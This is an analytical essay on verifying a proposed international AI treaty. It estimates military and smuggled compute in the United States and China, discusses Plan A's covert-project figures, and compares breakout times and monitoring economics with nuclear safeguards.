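The military still appears to use little computing for AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves). Stanley said that the Pentagon's agents processed 894 million tokens a day during the war with Iran. Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk, which estimates demand for AI computing, uses a conversion of about 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, 894 million tokens a day would take 47 H100e running continuously, or 85 if chips serving users are busy only about 55% of the time, as Corvino assumes.

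Including the Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, doesn't raise the total much. More than a million people have signed on to the portal. If each used 100,000 tokens a day, a hundred times what Corvino assumes for a casual user, serving them would take about 9,500 H100e.

Those estimates could easily be ten times too low. The largest models need more computing per token, agencies need capacity for wartime peaks, and token counts may leave out the processing of satellite images and intercepted signals. Corvino also estimates that worldwide token use is growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate demand for 9,500 H100e would grow to 180,000 in less than two years.

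So the requests are plausible as purchases for running models, but a large delivery might sit partly idle until demand caught up. The agencies could use the spare chips for training in the meantime, since Grace Blackwell systems are among the best available for both training and running models. Even a mature service with a fleet of about 320,000 H100e would have 145,000 idle on average at 55% utilisation, as Corvino defines it. However, which chips were idle would change from hour to hour, and the owner would have to turn users away to reserve a fixed block of them for 100 days.

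### China

Estimates for the Chinese military are far less reliable. Corvino estimates 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-adjacent uses and industrial systems combined, the figure he is "least confident in". Much of this may be used for surveillance, because China has 600 to 700 million cameras and matching faces or bodies across them takes a lot of computing. He says military AI use leaves "essentially no public trace".

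Corvino's 45,000 is the number of H100e that would have to run continuously to do the work, so the number installed would have to be larger. At his 55% utilisation it would be about 82,000, and across his full range of 40 to 70% it would be between 64,000 and 113,000. Most of that would presumably belong to police forces, city governments and companies.

The estimate leaves out training, which Corvino treats separately. He calculates that China would need about 128,000 H100e to do all its large training runs in clusters active four months a year. The organisations he counts include five "state and military-adjacent actors", but he gives no separate figure for them. If he is right, all of China's dedicated training clusters combined fall slightly short of the 145,000 in the base case.

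China's total stock is much larger. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the other ChinaTalk article, counted chips and estimated about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Corvino reached almost the same total by estimating demand. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that total because Corvino appears to allow for idle chips twice, once when he estimates the installed base and again when he scales it up to the whole fleet.

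About a million H100e, more than a third of Zakaria's total, is capacity that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) would probably not use it for secret work. About 1.8 million H100e are in China, including smuggled chips, and the base case would require 8% of that.

An army worried about foreign hardware would probably prefer domestic chips. These make up about half of that remainder, and most of them come from Huawei. Zakaria warns that nobody has established how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Corvino adds that Chinese developers need their best chips for training, so a PLA cluster might achieve less than you would expect from its H100e count.

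None of this shows the PLA's share. Defence Blog reports that the PLA has brought AI tools into intelligence work, drone operations and electronic warfare, but this doesn't show how many chips it has. An analyst could defend almost any figure from a few thousand H100e to more than 100,000. An American negotiator could not rule out that China's holdings were already close to the base case. A Chinese negotiator would have better evidence for the same fear about the United States, because American budget requests document its spending.

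### Other states

In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan. If a fifth of that 10% were in the public sector, as in the data as a whole, it would be 2% of the world's stock, or 400,000 H100e. That figure is too high for the reasons given earlier, and it includes every government laboratory and university outside the two leading countries. A single defence ministry elsewhere almost certainly has far fewer than 145,000 H100e.

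Such a ministry could still afford the few hundred H100e needed to break the draft treaty's limit.

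## What hidden or diverted commercial compute could add

Companies own most of the world's AI chips, and a determined government can get hold of them. The world's stock of about 20 million H100e is more than four hundred times what American agencies have announced. A state breaking a treaty could openly take over company clusters, reclassify some of them as military to bring them under an exclusion, or use chips it had never declared. A takeover would provide the most chips but be the hardest to hide. Undeclared chips would be far fewer, but a rival might never learn of them.

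### Taking over company clusters

In July 2025, Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated the most compute that the American government could gather by pooling the private sector's chips and buying more. It assumed that the government would spend the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. The project could then have about 27 million H100e and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That run assumes 8-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit arithmetic of the base case, the same chips would perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is still almost 190 times Grok 4's total.

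A shortage of electricity would probably not prevent this. Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could get that power from gas plants already planned for 2027, or requisition it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry.

For a state that has signed a treaty, 27 million H100e is an upper bound, because the project would need years of enormous chip purchases, which a treaty would presumably forbid. Berg and Ho also assume strong political support, and they warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Engineers would also need time for test runs, and GPT-4.5's training took longer than expected even at a much smaller scale. Without faster building, pooling alone would give the largest American project four to five times the compute it would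 otherwise have.

Breaking a treaty would take only a small part of the world's existing AI compute. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of that compute is in the United States, which would be about 15 million H100e. The Colossus 2 data centre alone, with about 1.5 million, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in ten days and would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. China has less compute, but all of the roughly 1.8 million H100e on its territory could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twelve times Grok 4's training compute, if the different makes of chip worked well together.

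Rivals would easily notice if a government seized a commercial cluster. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, inspectors would already know where the clusters were and would have monitoring equipment inside them, so the government would have to expel the inspectors or let them watch. The company's customers would lose service, and its employees would know why. But the government could still finish its training run before anyone responded.

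This alarm works only if inspectors check what the declared chips are used for as well as counting them. If they only counted chips, a ministry could leave a cluster in the company's hands and order the company to do the training run the ministry wanted, and the register would still be correct.

### Reclassifying commercial capacity

If a treaty excluded military compute without setting a limit, a state could enlarge its excluded stock without hiding anything. It could buy a company's data centre, lease it, or declare that the work there was for defence. The buildings, chips and most of the staff could stay the same. The base case's 145,000 H100e would be about 1% of the chips in the United States, or 8% of those in China.

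Detecting this mostly takes good records. With a register like the MIRI draft's, a rival would see a cluster leave the list. But under an exemption based on purpose, it couldn't tell whether the move was legitimate, so it might know exactly how many chips had become military and still be unable to identify a breach.

The boundary between commercial and military compute is already unclear. In the United States, companies own much of the hardware that runs classified work. In China, the *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, found that large new data centres were serving military applications. It also found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building AI data centres have documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. This does not mean that a tenth of the capacity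 is military, because a tie is not the same as military control and a company can come under sanctions for other reasons. But a Chinese negotiator could describe quite a lot of the capacity as either civilian or military, whichever suited China under the treaty.

Universities are also hard to classify. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips matter little by themselves, but a treaty would have to either exempt university laboratories that do defence research or open them to inspection.

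Armies can also benefit from commercial compute without owning any. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. They show the PLA buying advanced American chips, but also AI models that developers had trained on American compute or distilled from American models. When the army buys a model this way, the training happens on a commercial cluster, so a count of military chips would miss it, though monitoring at the commercial cluster might catch it.

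BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, has determined that advanced AI chips could be used for military intelligence and for work on weapons of mass destruction. American officials who hold that view will find it hard to accept a Chinese assurance that a commercial cluster is harmless, and Beijing can raise the same doubt about the clusters of every American company with a Pentagon contract.

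How much commercial compute a state could add this way depends on the wording of the exclusion. If it covered only chips owned by the armed forces, they would have to acquire a company's cluster before it qualified. If it covered any chips the armed forces used, any cluster with a defence contract might qualify. A cap on excluded chips would help under either wording, because each chip that a state moved into the excluded category would use up part of its allowance.

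### Chips that escape the records

Hidden compute is harder to estimate, because the best evidence comes from smugglers who were caught. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100e through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

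Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts from chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some shipments might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80%, guided partly by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

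The other starts from the market inside China, where journalists had found dozens of sellers. Following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then added an allowance for buyers who did not use brokers.

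The estimates combine the results of many runs of each calculation, using randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers and giving more weight to the diversion cases. The last column converts each median into a 100-day training run at 40% utilisation.

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Median H100e | 90% range | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted shipments | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
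| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| ChinaTalk, April 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's market calculation borrowed part of the CNAS method. The diversion estimate is more independent, but almost 90% of its alleged chips come from two cases, an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The indictment says explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in the alleged scheme, although other passages suggest that most of the scheme's servers did.

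Even the low end of the combined range is twice the 145,000 H100e needed for a run of Grok 4's size. This does not show that China could hide 660,000 H100e from inspectors, though. The smugglers were evading American customs officials, and many of the chips probably ended up in ordinary Chinese data centres that a treaty would require China to declare. Selling these chips is also legal in China, whereas a treaty would commit Beijing to helping find them. But the smugglers were mostly businesses trying to make money, and a government that had decided to cheat could spend far more and would control its own police.

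The estimate does show how many chips can drop out of the sellers' records. By Epoch AI's count, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States tightened its rules. A state that expected a treaty in two or three years would have a similar reason to buy chips early.

### How investigators find undeclared chips

The Megaspeed case shows how accounting can show that chips are missing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked the company's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. A treaty register would allow the same comparison for every large buyer, and factory records would show how many chips had to be accounted for. But a gap in the records doesn't show where the chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

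Following individual shipments is more precise but covers much less. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they suspected of heading for China, but only those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Public records also give a partial view. C4ADS used trade data for 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, while the Supermicro case alone involved $2.5 billion.

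Detection often comes late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier transactions, so investigators eventually learn about many more chips than they intercept. This late evidence is more useful for judging whether a state has cheated than for stopping a training run that takes 100 days.

Once the chips are running, analysts can look for their electricity use and heat. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus drew, 500,000 H100s would need 750 megawatts, which is very hard to conceal in one place. Berg and Ho's projection for 2027 implies less than 0.3 kilowatts per H100e, which would reduce the power needed for the same computing capacity to about 140 megawatts. Analysts would therefore have to lower the power level at which they start looking as chips improve. MIRI researchers judged that intelligence services could probably find a site of 10,000 H100e,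 but that judgement was about H100s and may be too optimistic for later chips.

A large hidden programme would need either a few conspicuous sites or dozens of less conspicuous ones. Each extra site needs builders, technicians and guards, any of whom might reveal the programme.

### Plan A and the chips it cannot find

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has tried to design an agreement that would survive some cheating. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A. The group also published a dire forecast of AI development in 2025 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

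Under Plan A, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can audit. Companies keep developing AI under a shared ceiling, which the two governments gradually raise. The governments then pause development when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, use those systems for safety research, and put off superintelligence until 2040. Unlike MIRI's halt, the plan lets declared compute grow enormously.

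*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. The post reports an estimate that this would locate 98.5% of chips. Alexander writes that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade before it could gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project behind the scenario, similarly report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

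A supplement on covert projects, quoted in reader comments under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement puts an 80% probability on that range. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States its side of the plan competently.

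The scenario puts world compute at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the recent total, with roughly half used for AI research and development. The range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The published central estimates do not quite match. A reader quoting the supplement gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, while a co-author's post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, gives a median of roughly 0.5% of world compute, or a million. The secret Chinese project in the scenario has only about 500,000. Detection may explain some of the difference, since one of the authors says the 1.5 million does not account for it.

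The number of missing chips also depends on whether the 98.5% refers to the world's chips or China's. 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million H100e. If China held about 15% of the world's stock, 1.5% of its chips would be 450,000 H100e, close to the 500,000 in the scenario.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of Plan A's range. The two figures measure different things, because a smuggled chip can still be in a data centre that satellites can see. But it would be rash to treat 98.5% as easy to achieve when 3% of the world's chips may already have been smuggled.

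### Why the hidden project is slow

In the scenario, racing companies would have reached superintelligence in about a year, but the secret project needs more than ten. A reader asked why, given that the plan makes most research public and the secret project could read it. One author replied that compute largely determines the speed of AI research. The secret project has 500,000 H100e, while the open industry has around 100 million for research, about 200 times as many.

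Researchers use compute to run experiments, train new models and, increasingly, run AI systems that do research. A project with 200 times less compute does less of all three, but its progress slows by less than a factor of 200 because some ideas need only small experiments and some work can't be done in parallel.

Suppose, as a simplification, that research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power. If the power is 0.5 (a square root), a project with 200 times less compute is about 14 times slower, which is close to what the scenario implies. The table shows how many years a hidden project would need to do one year of the open industry's work. The paper's own model has more parts, so the table tests the argument's sensitivity but cannot replace the model.

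| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | Power of 0.3 | Power of 0.5 | Power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 6 years | 22 years | 78 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

Under the square-root rule, the top of the range gives six years instead of fourteen. Research on algorithmic progress doesn't settle which exponent is right. Barnett's count of innovations that needed little compute supports a low one, while the evidence that the biggest gains need large scale supports a higher one.

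Public research would also help the hidden project. The co-author estimates how much of the world's AI progress a secret project could use, assuming that half of the progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. The project could use about 38% if all training code and algorithms were public, 24% if selected auditors saw the research and passed on only safety information, and 7% under strict secrecy. The authors prefer the open version because outsiders could check the companies' safety work. To limit what leaks, they would slow the development of new algorithms and let companies advance mainly by adding compute, which a covert project cannot copy.

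### What 500,000 chips could do in absolute terms

Relative speed is a poor guide to what the hidden project could train. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than three times Grok 4's training total, and more than the informal public estimates for Anthropic's Mythos. The project would pass the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit in about an hour and a half.

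The project would also have enough compute for experiments. A year-long programme of Grok 4's size would need 410,000 H100e if it split its compute between experiments and training as OpenAI does, and the project has more than that.

The chips look inadequate only in comparison with the compute everyone else would have. In ten years they would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, less than Berg and Ho's pooled national project could in 100 days with the same 16-bit arithmetic. If superintelligence takes vastly more compute than any 2026 model used, and the open projects stay far ahead, a secret project on this scale may never catch up. But that would not help a treaty meant to prevent a particular skill in cyberattack, since a run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP might well be enough to produce that skill.

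The reassurance also depends on the rest of the world continuing to develop AI. Under a MIRI-style halt, no faster legal project would stay ahead of the secret one, so the secret project's absolute speed would matter. It could spend ten or twenty years catching up while legal development was stopped.

### The dispute over the estimate

One of Plan A's authors conceded much of this in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. A critic proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He argued that the end of a deal would then be much less dangerous, because rebuilding would take ten to twenty years. The author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would then matter far more. In a world with little other compute, their owner might slowly improve its methods over a decade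 and reach automated AI research while the other governments were still negotiating.

The critic thought the danger was overstated. He put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70%, and expected the discoverers to bomb it. He also believed that chips mostly fail after about five years, though he was recalling that figure from memory and was unsure whether the supplement dealt with the problem. If he is right, a hidden project that needs more than ten years and has no supply of replacements would have to succeed early or find new chips, and each purchase would be another opportunity for detection. Another commenter doubted that fear of AI would keep governments honest, because each could still gain an advantage by cheating.

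Some readers thought the risk had been underestimated. One pointed out that a human brain is sometimes estimated to perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 1.5 million H100e would match at least 1.5 million brains. If a secret project found a method as efficient as the brain, it would have far more hardware than it needed. An author replied that this supported Plan A's approach, because slowing public algorithmic progress leaves less for a secret project to copy. The reader then asked what would stop the project from discovering the banned methods itself. Counting chips would not, so the answer has to rest on the claim that 500,000 H100e is too little compute to find them quickly.

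Another reader objected that someone would probably find and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and he wanted legal restrictions on sharing such research. The authors said they would consider harsher limits if governments were willing, but worried that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder to assess the risks. A participant in the discussion also pointed out that even if only officials in Washington and Beijing held such an algorithm, each government could run it without the other knowing.

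The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry also doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a better algorithm, and its rivals copying the method while an overloaded American agency was still asking questions. He guessed that governments could slow progress by a factor of two at most. If so, secret projects would benefit from much better methods than the 14-year estimate assumes, and the estimate would be too long.

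The sharpest disagreement is about declared chips. Because Plan A lets declared compute grow, a government that abandoned the deal would have far more chips to seize than it would today. Critics call this stock dry tinder. Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country's rival could easily attack them, and would have the owners destroy them if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the country that cheated first would already be ahead and could save its models before the buildings were destroyed. Its rival would then have little reason to carry out the threat to destroy them. One reader of the announcement also complained that the scenarios leave out a government takeover of the AI companies, although American law already provides some of the powers for one.

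In *Additional research for Plan A*, one team member writes that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. He thinks the prospects are good if the deal starts about a year before AI can automate the coding in AI research, and much worse if it starts later. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives one co-author's estimate of around 20% for the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side's hand. He puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades over the first ten years at about 50%, and governments could then seize the declared chips they host.

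## How much warning a breakout would leave

Other governments can stop a forbidden training run only if they learn of it before it ends. They can estimate the run's length from the number of chips and the size of the model. It is much harder to estimate how soon anyone outside would notice the run, especially when the chips are in a building that inspectors may not enter. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both problems for decades, and proposals for an AI treaty borrow heavily from their work.

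### The nuclear yardsticks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors plan around the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

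The IAEA's 2001 glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the rule that inspectors should aim to detect a theft in roughly that time. The last column gives the glossary's detection goals.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
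| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The times assume that the state has already built the factories, tested the processes and made every other part of the weapon. Even so, the goals give inspectors more time than the rule does. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion.

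In 2015 American negotiators used a simpler measure for Iran, breakout time, which they defined as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* gives that amount as 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90%. Iran's breakout time was then estimated at two to three months, and the Obama administration wanted it to be at least a year.

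The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* explains how the deal would provide that year. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) from about 19,000 to 6,104 and run only 5,060 of them. It would also shrink its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), the final agreement in July kept the one-year limit for ten years. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

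The year would have been worth much less without inspectors, who were to have regular access to every nuclear facility, continuous surveillance of uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, and the right to investigate suspicious sites anywhere in the country. If Iran had begun enriching to weapons grade, the inspectors would probably have noticed early, leaving most of the year for a response.

### The same calculation for chips

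A training threshold is an AI treaty's closest equivalent to the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards. The MIRI draft also takes the wording of its main purpose from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence without covering most household and personal use.

Breakout time is the FLOP a run needs divided by the speed the chips achieve, which the table calculates at 40% utilisation. The columns cover a run large enough to break the draft's ban, further training of an existing model using 5% of Grok 4's training compute, and a full run the size of Grok 4's.

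| H100e | 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58 days | 4 years | 79 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 5 months | 8 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 2 weeks | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 35 hours | 4 weeks |

Like the nuclear figures, these apply only if everything else is ready, including the training data and the software. Experiments and failed attempts would add to them. But a ministry could do much of that work beforehand, and small experiments may not break any rule.

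With 5,000 H100e, a ministry would pass the draft's limit in less time than it takes to shape plutonium metal into bomb parts. With 50,000, a training run of Grok 4's size would take ten months, almost as long as the one-year breakout time that negotiators wanted for Iran. The compute needed to match a given model falls as training methods improve, whereas the IAEA glossary gave the same quantities of plutonium and uranium in 2022 as in 2001. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, matching Grok 4 would take about three months for a run begun one year later and about one month for a run begun two years later.

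### What an inspector would miss

Nuclear accounting works because diverted material leaves a gap in the records. A chip that has spent three months training a forbidden model is still in its rack with the same serial number, so an inventory would not reveal the training. *If you can't trust, then verify* bases its comparison of nuclear arms control and AI on tracking one scarce resource, fissile material in one case and chips in the other. It also acknowledges that the same racks can do both permitted and forbidden work, so counting them is only part of verifying compliance.

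Inspectors need equipment inside a building to see what the chips there are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that such monitoring could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to check the results without exposing secrets. An excluded site would presumably have no such hardware and send no results to be checked.

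Nuclear inspectors also learn something when a state denies them access, which the IAEA's 2001 glossary lists among the anomalies that might indicate diversion. If a treaty excludes military computing from inspection, a rival learns nothing from being denied access to it, because both sides agreed to that in advance.

A training run at an excluded site could begin and end undetected. Suppose a ministry trains a model for ten months on 50,000 H100e. If a rival's intelligence service takes eight months to become convinced that the run is under way, the rival has two months of warning. If the service takes a year, the rival has no warning, and attacking the data centre at that point would do little good because the weights could already be stored elsewhere. With only 500 H100e, the ministry would need years to train a model of that size, so the rival would have years to act.

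Governments would also disagree about what they had seen. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missile launches and each side knows the other can detect them. The critic asked readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one might have happened. That argument concerned threats to destroy declared data centres, but it applies even more to a closed military site, where the experts would have less evidence.

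An analysis in War on the Rocks similarly applies the methods of arms control to AI without claiming that the two strategic situations are alike. One of its criteria for any monitoring scheme is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

### Signs from outside the fence

Rivals would still have some evidence about an excluded site. The table lists the main kinds, roughly in the order they would appear.

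| Sign | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The most compute the site could have | What the chips do |
| Staff | Whether the site has people able to train large models | Which models they work on |
| Electricity and heat | How hard the chips are working | Whether the work is training |
| The model's effects | That someone has a new ability | Who trained it, where and when |

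Chip purchases are the most useful warning sign because they appear early. The Pentagon is publicly seeking $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal, and a delivery on that scale would take years. A rival can estimate the shortest time a training run could take by dividing the computation it requires by the speed of the largest plausible chip stock. Tracking purchases works less well for China, whose military purchases leave much less trace, and it works poorly in any country when only a few hundred chips are involved.

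At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 290 H100s would draw less than half a megawatt, which a large military base could easily handle. The 145,000 in the base case would draw about 220 megawatts, or perhaps 45 megawatts with the newest chips, and would need a substantial power supply.

The daily pattern of power use might help a little to reveal a training run. Machines that answer soldiers' questions are probably busier at some hours than others, whereas a training run keeps a steady load for weeks. But a warhead simulation can also run for weeks, and an operator who expected satellites overhead could fill the quiet hours with dummy jobs. Power data are better for ruling out a run, because a site that never draws more than a tenth of its full load cannot be using all its chips to train a model.

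Staffing could reveal what military computers are being used for, which no meter can show. An intelligence service might notice company engineers moving to posts that need a security clearance, or specialists who stop publishing. But a lawful project, such as the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data, would recruit the same kinds of people, so only an insider could confirm whether the work broke the treaty.

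The model's effects would come too late to give warning. A rival might suffer unusually skilled intrusions into its networks, or see the other country's AI companies make sudden progress that no published work could explain. Either would suggest that a breakout had already succeeded, but a new commercial model could have the same effects.

### Why the warning shrinks with time

The longer a pause lasted, the less time there would probably be to respond to a breakout, even if monitoring stayed equally good. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models this argument. In the model, two rival countries agree to stop improving their AI, and one is six months behind the other.

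The model measures AI capability on a scale from a system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed needs 18 months to go from the bottom of the scale to the top. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already learned, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

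Suppose the leader stops and the follower doesn't. The follower moves quickly at first, then slows because there is less left to copy. In a simplified version, where its own research runs at a constant speed, it draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. In the full example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up although it is only six months behind.

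Once both countries stop, the gap between them stays fixed, but they keep buying chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The later in the pause a follower secretly resumes work, the more chips it has and the sooner it closes the gap. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to close the gap, minus any time the leader takes to restart.

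| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

The next step is to work out whether the two countries would still want the agreement. Each can pay for monitoring, and m is the number of times a month that monitoring would, on average, expose a cheat. The chance of exposing one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives the outcomes values in arbitrary units. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat that is exposed in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

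m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the window is shorter. Monitoring costs 27 units for each unit of m, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 units it gains by choosing restraint over racing, so m cannot exceed 0.0556. The window must then be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be possible, but it would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement.

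Small changes to the inputs move that date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
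| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Almost all the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control. He says the dates are boundaries for the stated inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of it himself.

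I would trust the direction of the result but ignore the exact month. As long as two countries keep their AI at the same level and keep adding chips, a secret project that starts later will go faster, whichever arbitrary values are used. This would change only if compute also stopped growing, as it might under a stricter treaty like MIRI's.

In the example, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout at the start of the pause has only a 32% chance of exposing one in time. (The IAEA's 2001 glossary treats 90% as a high chance of detection and 20% as a low one.) That is enough to deter a government because it has much to lose if caught, but one that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would pay for.

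### What the model implies for excluded compute

Gan does not discuss military exclusions, so what follows is an inference from his model and not one of its results.

The cost of monitoring in the model covers only resources. It leaves out the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets, which is why armed forces want an exclusion. If an exclusion means that the same spending exposes fewer cheats, the agreement in the example could fail. At the start of the pause, it fails if monitoring becomes less than about 57% as effective. An exclusion could easily reduce effectiveness that much if it covered the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat.

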